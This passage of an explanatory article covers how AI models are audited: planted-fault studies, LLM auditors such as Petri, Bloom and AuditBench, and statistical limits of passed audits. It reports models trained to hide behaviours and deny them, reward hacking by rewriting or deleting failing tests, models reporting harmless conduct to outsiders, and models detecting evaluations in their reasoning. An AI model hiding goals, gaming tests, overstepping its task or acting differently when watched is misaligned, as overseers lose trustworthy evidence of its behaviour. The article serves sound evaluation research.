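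Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65, as can happen when families take dying patients home. The auditor identified this group in all six runs. In six runs on a network trained on accurate records, it raised one false alarm, for a shift of 0.53 that barely exceeded the limit.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), Liu and Yang moved on to data from real patients. They trained eight models on data from the International Stroke Trial to predict how patients fare in the six months after a stroke. They then made three copies of each model and added one flaw to each copy. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, seeing only the model's predictions for patients that GPT-6 Astra had made up. They told it to look for three kinds of problem, but not that anyone had planted flaws.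 A program scored its reports by rules fixed before the first run.

| Planted flaw | Example | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk too low for one group | Women who have lost half their field of vision | 24 of 24 |
| Risk factor reversed | An irregular heartbeat lowers the risk | 21 of 24 |
| Implausible step | Risk jumps above age 69 | 24 of 24 |

The auditor's sensitivity was therefore 69/72, or 96%. All three misses were of the same flaw, the smallest of the reversals. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 flaws, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%.

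### Counting false alarms

The false-alarm rate in the stroke study depends on what counts as a false alarm. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 runs on models without a planted flaw, and averaged 17 problems per run. Across all the models, a program could check 1,089 reports, and 60% of them failed. The researchers had expected at most 10% to fail.

In 63% of these failures, the model did what the auditor reported, but the effect was below the required size of 0.25 in log-odds. Nearly all of these effects were small steps in models built from decision trees, whose outputs change in steps by design. In another 12%, the reported behavior occurred for some patients but not on average. The researchers could not find the reported behavior in the remaining 164 cases, which make up 15% of the checkable reports.

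The same auditor had raised no false alarms on the control networks in the haemorrhage study, but that study counted only large effects at two locations. The eight original stroke models also had no planted faults, but they had learned from real, noisy data, so they were not fault-free in the same sense as the control networks.

A stricter size limit would reduce false alarms, but it could also discard biases that matter. When about half of all applicants get a loan, the loan screener's 3.7-point religion effect is a shift of about 0.15 in log-odds, which is also the median size of the small steps that failed the check. Most of the planted flaws were shifts of 1.0, which would lower a 50% risk to 27% or raise it to 73%. A sensitivity of 96% for flaws of that size is weak evidence of how well the auditor detects biases as small as the screener's.

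In 68 of the 69 runs where GPT-6 Astra found a planted flaw, it listed that flaw first. On models without a planted flaw, the first problem it listed passed the check in 6 runs, and in 11 runs the researchers could not find the problem in the model. A user who reads only the first item would therefore see nearly every planted flaw that GPT-6 Astra found, but would often investigate a nonexistent problem when the model had no planted flaw.

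Auditors can also invent faults when they have too much to read. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) reports that a language model made up plausible absurdities when researchers asked it to find planted ones in more documents than it could process.

### Comparison with purpose-written scripts

On the stroke models, an ordinary script written by Liu and Yang did at least as well. It found all 24 flaws, and none of its reports failed the check. The comparison favours the script because they knew the three kinds of flaw, gave it a list of established risk factors, and had it measure effects the same way the check did. In the haemorrhage study, one script found the women farmers in under a second but put the age boundary at 70 instead of 65, and another script missed the group. GPT-6 Astra put the boundary almost exactly at 65.

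The language model's advantage is that it can design a search without being told what form the fault takes. But these studies do little to test this, because the stroke prompt named the three kinds of problem and the haemorrhage audits asked for subgroups. A lender that suspects a particular fault should probably write a script to check for it. For faults that nobody suspects, a language model could propose candidates and a script could check each one before a person reads the list.

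### True of the model, but not of the patients

A report can describe a model correctly and still be wrong about the world. Suppose a stroke model predicts a higher risk for patients who took aspirin and woke up with symptoms. An auditor that reports this pattern describes the model correctly, but the model may have learned the pattern from a few patients who happened to do badly. In that case, the pattern wouldn't help a doctor judge the next patient's risk.

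Liu and Yang measured both kinds of accuracy. GPT-6 Astra's formulas reproduced the models' predictions closely, with an average R² of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers then took 601 relationships that the auditor had called unexpected in the eight original models and tested them on patients who joined the trial later. Only 11% held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. A standard statistical scan of the patient data produced a shorter list, of which 28% held up.

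That last comparison is not quite fair, because the scan listed only its strongest candidates. After the researchers removed the relationships that failed a check on the training data, the rates were 33% for the auditor and 30% for the scan. Most of the auditor's remaining discoveries were also on the scan's list.

The simulated patients in the haemorrhage study show where the other relationships come from, because the researchers knew which relationships were real. On control networks, where no laboratory value affected survival, GPT-6 Astra still listed three to eight unexpected relationships per run. These were small irregularities the networks had learned in training, and the auditor reported their sizes correctly. Checking several networks does not reliably filter them out. Three networks trained on different resamples of the same patients shared some relationships that did not exist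 in the simulation.

The same distinction applies to writing style in the lender's case. An audit can show that the loan screener approves formal applications more often, but no number of queries to the screener can show whether people who write formally repay more often, because that depends on the borrowers.

### Auditors that build whole scenarios

A clinical model returns one number for each patient, so an auditor can test it by requesting thousands of predictions. Some faults of language models appear only over a long conversation or while the model is using tools, so the auditor has to create a situation in which they can occur. Anthropic released Petri for this purpose in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of what to test, such as whether a model will expose wrongdoing at the company where it works. Petri's auditor plays the user, can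 invent tools such as email and the results they return, and adapts the scenario to what the target does. The judge then scores the transcript.

In one set of audits, the target had a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and the documents contained evidence of wrongdoing. Several models tried to report it to outsiders. They did so more often when their instructions gave them more freedom to act and when the company's leaders were involved. Some models tried to report even harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in sweets. The researchers changed one element of the scenario at a time, which applied the matched-pair method to whole situations, although the rest of each conversation could also vary.

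Petri is designed to discover behaviours, while its companion, Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures how often a known behaviour occurs. In Bloom, one model studies a description of the behaviour and writes many scenarios that might bring it out. Another model then acts out the scenarios with the target, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. Anthropic has since combined the two tools in Petri 3.0.

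Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on planted faults by giving Claude models hidden instructions to behave in ten odd ways, such as becoming increasingly cheerful. Bloom clearly distinguished the altered models from the same models without the instructions for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, where the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one, so there was little difference for Bloom to detect. The researchers also compared scores from different judge models with human scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated most strongly with the human scores, at 0.86, though the researchers had refined the judging instructions partly by studying Claude's mistakes.

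Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, set auditors a harder task. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An auditor built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. Adding the best tool, which had another model write varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

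Giving the auditor summaries of Petri conversations lowered its success rate slightly, to 30.9%. The summaries helped it catch models that gave in to users too easily (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but it caught excessive concern for animal welfare less often (37 of 64, down from 60). Auditors that read the summaries asked far fewer questions of their own and often pursued ideas from Petri's standard seeds, many of which concern sabotage.

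These figures measure sensitivity, with no matching false-alarm rate. A run succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right, so the other nine could be wrong without lowering the score. Every model in the set had a planted behaviour, so the test could not measure how often the auditor reports one in a model that has none.

### One target, many scores

Without planted faults, it is hard to tell whether a high score reflects the target or the auditor. Slater and colleagues used Petri to study reward hacking, such as rewriting a failing test so that it passes. They varied what the auditor received before it began. Some auditors got a real codebase as inspiration, and others got transcripts of the target's earlier attempts at a benchmark of impossible programming tasks. The table gives average scores out of 10, nearly all from 20 conversations each:

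| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5's scores as a target ranged from 1.3 to 9.1, although the model had not changed. The codebase clearly lowered the scores only when Grok was the auditor, but GPT-5.6 Sol's scores were already close to the minimum of 1 and had little room to fall.

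The auditors that received transcripts also received the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark. When Slater and colleagues supplied the abstract alone, it produced most of the rise in scores, so the rise is weaker evidence than it seems that an auditor can learn a target's weaknesses from its record. The abstract explains how to make a programming task impossible and mentions that models may delete failing tests, so it probably gave auditors a method they could use on any target. In scenarios that another team had written for the same behaviour, transcripts did not raise the scores, while codebases still lowered them in three of the four pairings. For sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests, neither resource had a consistent effect.

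The codebase may have lowered the score for at least two reasons. It may have limited the auditor to a setting where the target had few chances to cheat, which would make the audit less sensitive. Or it may have made the scenario more realistic, and the target may cheat less when the work seems real. If the second explanation is right, the lower score is a better guide to how the target behaves in ordinary use. The judges rated Grok's scenarios as more realistic with the codebase, but this does not rule out the first explanation. Repeating the experiment on a model trained to cheat, and on one without that training, would show whether the codebase makes auditors miss real faults.

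Instructions can matter as much as materials. In the haemorrhage study, Liu and Yang at first told GPT-6 Astra only to answer the user's request. Without a calculator, it declined all three audits of the biased network on the grounds that the task was underspecified. After they added a paragraph telling it to choose a sensible interpretation and continue, it found the biased group in two of three runs. Sensitivity therefore depends on the whole set-up, including the model, its tools and its instructions.

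Scores can still be useful for comparisons if the set-up stays fixed. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compared safe models with copies that had lost their tendency to refuse harmful requests. With Petri, a randomly chosen run on an unsafe copy looked worse than one on a safe model more than 99% of the time. That is reassuring, but the difference between the models was very large, and a lender comparing two reputable loan screeners needs to detect a much smaller one.

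The same researchers tested their own tool, SimpleAudit, with auditors and judges of different sizes. The target accounted for more of the variation in scores than either the auditor or the judge did. They argue that a strict judge does little harm to a comparison, because taking 10 points off both models leaves the gap unchanged. The auditor is a bigger problem, because a weak one may not apply enough pressure to expose a fault, while a very strong one can drive every safe model to a low score and erase the differences between them. Gautam and colleagues therefore recommend matching the auditor's ability to that of the targets. This advice suits a buyer choosing between models, but a developer looking for faults before release would want the strongest auditor.

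### From planted faults to natural ones

An auditor that finds 96% of planted faults can be expected to find about 96% of natural ones only if the two kinds are equally easy to find. Planted faults may be easier, because people can plant only the faults they think of, and a language model that has learned from people's writing may look for the same ones.

Suppose a model has 100 natural faults, 60 of kinds that a researcher might think to plant and 40 of kinds that nobody would. If an auditor finds 95% of the first group and 5% of the second, it finds 57 + 2 = 59 faults. A test with planted faults would put its sensitivity at 95%, and planting more would not correct the figure, because they would all be of kinds researchers think of. The reward model that gave higher scores to text with triple spaces between words had a fault that nobody would think to plant.

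Software engineers have long used planted faults, and their experience supports a more optimistic view. According to the coupling effect, a hypothesis from 1978, tests sensitive enough to catch all simple errors will also catch more complex ones. Studies of ordinary software, including one at Google, found that tests which catch planted bugs tend to catch real ones too, so a thorough test can expose faults its author did not anticipate.

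AI models may differ, because they learn their behaviour from data. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, compared 86 real faults in neural networks with faults planted before training, for instance by mislabelling data, and faults planted by altering the trained network. For each real fault, they measured how likely an input that exposed a planted fault was to expose the real one too. This likelihood was highest for faults planted before training in 56 of the 86 cases, including ties.

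This is a reason to give more weight to the case of the women farmers in the haemorrhage study, where the researchers corrupted the training records, than to the stroke flaws, which they added to the output of finished models. But the question about faults nobody has imagined remains open. People had already noticed, documented and made reproducible all 86 real faults, so this set also leaves out whatever people tend to overlook.

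GPT-6 Astra could not have guessed from medical knowledge which invented laboratory value mattered, but it found the relationship every time. An auditor that can examine a model systematically therefore does not need to suspect the right input in advance. However, the relationships had simple forms, and the networks had at most 20 inputs. A language model can receive any text, so its auditor has to rely much more on guesses about where to look.

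How a researcher plants a fault also affects how hard it is to find. In *AuditBench*, auditors succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. They succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned the same 14 behaviours from examples and had stronger training against confessing. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should check how natural models with planted faults are before using them to test auditors.

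Tests on planted faults could overestimate or underestimate how well an auditor finds natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted behaviours, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite it as a reason to think that planted faults may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually in ordinary training. However, most natural biases should be easier to find than the ones in *AuditBench*, because models have had no special training to hide them.

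A lender could test how much an auditor depends on guessing the right kind of fault. The lender would first ask the auditor to list the faults it would look for in a loan screener. People who had not helped to build the auditor would then plant some faults from the list and others, not on it, drawn from customer complaints and past accidents. If the auditor found 95% of the listed faults and 30% of the others, the 95% rate would apply only to faults the auditor already looks for.

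## What a failed or a passed audit proves

Suppose an auditor finds that the loan screener wrongly rejects half of all creditworthy seasonal workers. The lender now knows that the screener is unreliable for at least one kind of applicant, and thousands of correct decisions about other people would not change that. If the auditor finds nothing, the lender knows much less, because the screener may fail on a kind of applicant the auditor never tried. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) builds a statistical framework around this asymmetry.

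The asymmetry applies to groups of inputs, not single answers. Every system makes some mistakes, so one wrongly rejected seasonal worker shows only that the screener is imperfect. An auditor needs to find enough errors to rule out chance before concluding that the screener is unreliable for seasonal workers.

A passed audit is still evidence. How much it proves, and about what, depends largely on how the auditor chose the inputs.

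### Three hundred random cases without a failure

Suppose the lender draws 300 of last year's applications at random, and the screener decides all of them correctly. If the screener's true error rate is p, the chance of 300 correct decisions is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% when p is 1%. The lender can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, meaning that a higher rate would produce this result less than 5% of the time.

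For n random cases without a failure, the upper limit is roughly

maximum error rate ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who reported a series of operations without complications. It works well when n is above 30.

An audit needs a very large sample to rule out rare failures. Ruling out an error rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no errors, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that ruling out a rate of one in a billion takes about three billion.

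*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that the same clean test result can be strong evidence that a common fault has become less frequent, but almost no evidence if the fault is rare. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers at an old rate or at half that rate, and 520 independent prompts produce no harmful answers. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, this result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely.

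The 1% limit also applies only to the population the lender sampled, which was last year's applicants as a whole. The error rate could be higher among next year's applicants or within a particular group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule of three can be applied to subgroups. If 2% of applicants are seasonal workers, a random sample of 300 contains about six of them. Six correct decisions are compatible with an error rate of up to 39% for seasonal workers (calculated with the exact formula, because six is too few for the rule of three).

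Random sampling does catch errors on a small group if the screener always fails on it. If the screener were wrong about every seasonal worker, a random sample of 300 applications would almost certainly include at least one error. A sample of that size would have a 22% chance of missing a group that made up 0.5% of applicants.

The cases must also be independent. Test sets often contain many variations on a few templates, and a system that handles one variation will probably handle the others. Kaur corrects for this with a version of the formula for judges whose errors are correlated:

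effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of cases per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten cases per template and a correlation of 0.1, 300 cases are worth about 158 independent ones, which raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur describes this correction as an approximation, but a test set made of near-copies clearly proves less than its size suggests.

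### Chosen inputs and average error rates

The rule of three does not apply to inputs that an auditor has chosen for their difficulty. The screener described earlier had a 2% error rate because it was wrong about all 200 seasonal workers among 10,000 applicants. An auditor who suspects the problem and tests 100 seasonal workers and 100 others finds a 50% error rate. Testing 190 seasonal workers and 10 others would give 95%, because the rate depends mainly on the mix of applicants the auditor chooses.

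A clean result on chosen inputs doesn't establish the error rate for groups that those inputs don't represent. An auditor who tries 300 unusual applications and finds no errors has not shown that the error rate is below 1% for ordinary applicants.

There is an exception if the auditor knows how likely each input was to be chosen. In the example, the auditor tested 100 of 200 seasonal workers, so each one stands for 2 applicants. If the other 100 were a random sample of the remaining 9,800, each of them stands for 98. The estimated error rate is then

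(100 × 2 + 0 × 98) / 10,000 = 2%

which is correct. *CELEUS* (2026) presents a more elaborate version of this method. It selects informative test cases from a fixed pool more often than others, then weights the results by the selection probabilities. It reached a set level of precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated cases than the methods it was compared with.

Estimating a failure rate from a sample of test cases works only if every case in the pool has some chance of selection. When a language model generates a test input, nobody knows how probable that input was, and inputs the model would never generate have no chance of selection. Such an audit can show that failures exist, but it cannot measure how common they are.

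### The definition of a failure mode

Since a targeted audit cannot estimate an average, Zhou and colleagues ask whether it can answer a different question: is there any sizeable group of inputs on which the system does badly? They call such a group a failure mode. Formally, a group S is a failure mode if

μ(S) ≥ ε and V(S) < q

where μ(S) is the group's share of all inputs, V(S) is the system's average score on the group, ε is the minimum size, and q is the lowest acceptable score. A lender might set the minimum size at 5% of applications and the threshold at 90% accuracy.

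The minimum size prevents an auditor from calling a handful of mistakes a group, but the definition is still strict because a group's members need not have anything in common. Seasonal workers make up only 2% of applicants, too few to count on their own. With any 300 of the other applicants added, the group reaches 5% and has an accuracy of 60%.

In general, a system that always fails on the same inputs can meet the lender's standard only if those inputs make up at most 0.5% of the total. The standard is much more demanding than 90% accuracy sounds. But in practice, an auditor can find a failure mode only if something about the inputs in it makes their failures predictable.

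### Betting that the system will fail

A null hypothesis is a claim that a statistical test tries to reject. Zhou and colleagues set up two of them:

| | Claim | If the test rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Model's null | The system has no failure mode | The system fails the audit |
| Auditor's null | This auditor's strategy will find a failure mode | The system passes this audit |

If the test rejects neither claim, the audit is inconclusive.

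To test the model's null, the auditor bets against the system. The auditor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money, picks a group that might be a failure mode, and draws an input from that group at random. The answer then changes the auditor's money by the ratio

chance of this result if accuracy is 70% / chance of this result if accuracy is 90%

The lender's threshold is 90% accuracy, and the auditor guesses that the system is 70% accurate on a failure mode. A wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.7 / 0.9 ≈ 0.78. Three wrong answers in a row turn 1 unit into 27.

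The bar for rejecting the model's null is 20. If the system has no failure mode, its accuracy is at least 90% on every group the auditor may pick. At exactly 90%, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 1

and at higher accuracy it is below 1. The auditor therefore cannot expect to gain money, however cleverly the groups are chosen. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20, or 5%.

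The method suits a real audit because the auditor can look at each result, switch to a more promising group, and stop at any time without invalidating the result. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains that choosing when to quit cannot make a fair game favourable. An ordinary p-value lacks this protection, so Arcuschin and colleagues had to require stronger evidence in the early stages of their search.

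The auditor also needs no separate correction for testing many groups, because all the bets use the same money and every failed guess reduces it. The table shows how many right answers the auditor can afford:

| Wrong answers | Most right answers that leave at least 20 units | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 21.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 23.1 |
| 5 | 9 | 25.3 |

The auditor needs about 20 tests on average if the accuracy on the chosen group really is 70%, but around 160 if it is 80%, because the money grows much more slowly. Above about 81%, the auditor tends to lose money, even though any group below 90% counts as a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested a version that adjusts the 70% guess as results come in.

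An auditor who needs time to learn can also divide the money among bets that start at different times. With a single bet, ten right answers at the start reduce the money to 0.08 units, and the auditor then needs six failures in a row instead of three. If the auditor reserves a tenth of the money for a bet that starts at the eleventh test, five failures in a row are enough.

Reaching 20 shows that at least one of the groups the auditor bet on is a failure mode, but not necessarily which one. If every bet was on seasonal workers, that group is the failure mode, but if the auditor bet on several groups, the developer needs further tests before trying to fix the problem.

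The result also depends on the auditor drawing inputs at random from a large enough group. If an auditor invents the three most confusing applications a seasonal worker could submit, and the screener fails on all of them, this does not show that it fails on seasonal workers in general. For audits in which language models write the inputs, like those described earlier, Zhou and colleagues say that auditors should describe the result in terms of the inputs the generator produces, and that the failure mode they find may be smaller than the minimum size in real use.

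### What it takes to pass

To test the auditor's null, the lender first gives the auditor a budget of m tests to find a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid statistical test can usefully reject this null before the auditor has used the whole budget. The auditor might still find a failure mode on the next test, however well the system has done so far.

Once the budget is spent, a new bet also runs in the other direction. Suppose it compares an accuracy of 95% with the threshold of 90%. A right answer multiplies the money by 0.95 / 0.9 ≈ 1.06, and a wrong answer halves it. The system then needs 56 right answers to reach 20 units, plus about 13 more for each wrong answer. With a budget of 40, the system needs at least 95 tests to pass but can fail after three.

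A pass also proves less than it seems to. It shows only that the groups the auditor chose after using up the budget were not all failure modes. The system may still have a failure mode that this auditor did not find. In that case, both null hypotheses are false, and the verdict "passed this audit" is correct but misleading.

Zhou and colleagues prove that if the auditor's strategy is consistent, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows without limit. A consistent strategy eventually settles on groups below the threshold whenever a failure mode exists. If the auditor settles on a failing group, then a failure mode exists, and if a consistent auditor never settles on one, then there is none.

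Half of this proof restates the assumption that the auditor is strong enough. The theorem is still useful because it identifies what a lender would have to establish before treating a pass as proof of reliability. Some strategies meet the condition, such as sampling at random while training a model to predict where the system fails. But the guarantee applies only to an unlimited number of tests, so it doesn't cover the first 95. A language model that runs only the tests it generates may not meet the condition, because it could generate tests forever without trying the right group.

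### How the tests performed

Zhou and colleagues tried the method on 448 difficult science questions, simulating systems that were weak in chemistry to various degrees. The threshold was 85% accuracy. One auditor trained small neural networks to predict from a question's text whether the system would get it wrong, and updated them after every answer. Others followed fixed plans, such as sampling equally from every subject and level.

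The auditor that learned from its results detected the weakness much more often than the fixed plans, which frequently passed systems that were weak in chemistry. An auditor told about the weakness in advance needed only about 15 to 25 questions. When the simulated system had no failure mode, no method reported one.

Chemistry made up 187 of the 448 questions (42%), so this failure mode was far larger than the 5% minimum. The experiment is good evidence that the betting method works as intended, but it does not show how well these auditors would find a failure mode near the minimum size.

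A second experiment used a real system, which extracts information about patients' housing, drug use and other social needs from clinical notes. It agreed with human experts on 88% of 2,268 items, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and 11 of them fell below the 83% threshold. The auditor received only the text of the notes and the category definitions, yet it learned to sample the weak categories most often.

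Each category contains only 3.6% of the items, which is below the 5% minimum for a failure mode. The two weakest categories together make up 7.1% of the items and have an average agreement of 63%, which easily qualifies. A search that tested each category separately would have discarded all of them, so it is useful for an auditor to be able to combine groups.

Zhou and colleagues used automated auditors in their experiments and left audits by people working with AI to future research. They also warned against claiming that a system is reliable overall because it passed an audit by a weak auditor.

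### From "the audit found nothing" to "the system is reliable"

Lenders and developers often want to draw exactly that conclusion. It needs several premises:

1. If the screener had a failure mode, the auditor would have found it.
2. The judge would have recognised the wrong decisions.
3. Any failure mode below the minimum size is too small to matter.
4. The test inputs represent the applications the screener will receive.
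5. A decision that was right once will be right again.

**A strong auditor.** The lender can estimate the auditor's strength from its sensitivity and false-alarm rate on models with and without planted faults. Kaur shows how to combine the two. Suppose the lender initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the screener has a serious fault. If the auditor flags 90% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones, a clean report multiplies the odds of a fault by

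(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9

and the chance of a fault falls to 10%. If the auditor flags 90% of faulty models but also 85% of sound ones, a clean report lowers the chance only to 40%. A high success rate at finding faults is therefore not enough to make a clean report convincing.

Kaur also points out that a hundred attempts by one auditor, each building on the last, amount to a single trial of that auditor's approach. If the auditor started from a mistaken idea, all hundred may share it. Another audit counts as a second trial only if it starts with no information from the first.

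When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long. An AI audit needs similar scrutiny because its judge can miss errors. If the judge catches every wrong decision, 300 random cases without a reported error put the true error rate below about 1%. That limit rises to about 2% if the judge misses half of all wrong decisions, and to about 10% if it misses 90% of them.

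A system can also fail an audit because the judge made mistakes. In the betting example, a judge that wrongly marks 30% of correct answers as errors would make a perfect system look 70% accurate, and the system would probably fail within about 20 tests. The betting method protects against unlucky samples, but not against incorrect scores. Before acting on a failure, the lender should have a person check the decisions the judge marked as wrong.

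If an audit covers only groups that make up at least 5% of applicants, then for a lender with 100,000 applicants a year, it leaves out any group of fewer than 5,000 people. That minimum may be acceptable for a system that recommends films, but probably not for one that decides who gets a loan. A smaller minimum requires more tests. To have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group in a random sample, an auditor needs about 60 cases if the group makes up 5% of inputs, 300 if it makes up 1%, and 3,000 if it makes up 0.1%.

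Passing an audit on one population of prompts doesn't show that a system will rarely fail on another, unless there is some reason to think the two are alike. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. By one measure of similarity in wording, the test prompts scored 0.18 with each other and only 0.057 with the real requests. They can still be good tests, because their designers meant them to resemble attacks, not ordinary use.

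A mismatch between test inputs and real use can be hard to detect. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyses systems that misbehave only in a context that is rare in testing but common in use. If one in every 1,000 test inputs contains that context, 300 random tests have a 74% chance of missing it entirely. The tests would then give the auditor no information about how the system behaves in that context, however carefully the judge scored the answers.

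A passed audit also proves less the more the agent is used. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an audit of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous four-stage task. The auditor starts the agent at each stage ten times, and it fails every time. If every failure in use sends the agent back to the beginning, the auditor can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the whole task is below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the auditor can say the same for only 10 attempts. Both figures depend on the agent being no more likely to succeed in use than in the test, which the audit cannot show.

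### Right once and right every time

The last premise, that a model will repeat a correct answer, is easy to overlook because most tests ask each question once. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested it on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They wrote 136 groups of four similar questions. The questions in each group were equally difficult but differed in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

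Suppose a model answers a question correctly in five of the six runs. Its accuracy on a single try is 5/6, or 83%. But the chance that four runs picked at random from the six are all correct is much lower:

C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5 / 15 = 33%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Multiplying this figure across the four questions in a group gives the chance that all 16 answers are right. Kelly and colleagues use this as their main measure of reliability:

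| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 answers in a group right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Each of the five got at least one question right in every group, so they would have scored 100% on a test that gave credit for a single success.

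Some decline is inevitable when a test requires 16 right answers instead of one. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The top models did much better because their errors were concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest from questions it got right in only some runs.

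A right answer to one question also did not reliably predict right answers to its close variants. When one of the top 12 models made any error in a group of four questions, it usually erred on just one and answered the other three correctly every time. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined. An auditor who had tried only those three would have found few errors, and using a different model as the auditor might not have helped, since so many models shared the error.

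Kelly and colleagues also used targeted inputs, keeping only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, so the 86% does not measure how reliable these models are in everyday use. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly on a single try, but nobody tested whether they would be right 16 times in a row. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, so a loan screener that reads only text might do better. Even on groups of questions without pictures, though, the nine best models got all 16 answers right only 83% to 97% of the time.

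If the lender's audit runs each application once, it can bound the screener's average error rate but can't show which decisions are stable. If the screener decides an application correctly 90% of the time, a single run will usually show no error, while six runs have a 47% chance of showing at least one. With a budget of 300 runs, the lender can test 300 applications once each, which gives the tightest bound on the average error rate, or 50 applications six times each, which gives a looser bound but reveals more of the decisions that change from run to run.

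## Whether audit results hold in real use and over time

Even if the lender runs every test application six times, the audit shows only how the screener treated test applications, in one kind of decision, on the days of the audit. The results may not hold in real use if the screener behaves differently when it detects a test, if the lender uses it for a different kind of decision, or if the developer changes the model.

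### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) reports an early measurement in which models often recognised that they were being tested. Newer benchmarks such as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measure this ability in more recent models.

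The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some models before release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of runs a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

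Anthropic's own November 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 gives a lower figure because it counts something narrower. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

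A model's awareness that it is being evaluated does not harm an audit if the model behaves the same way regardless, a property cheema calls evaluation invariance. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* criticises Anthropic for not reporting how awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without the direction and size of the effect, nobody can tell whether the audit made the model look better or worse than it is.

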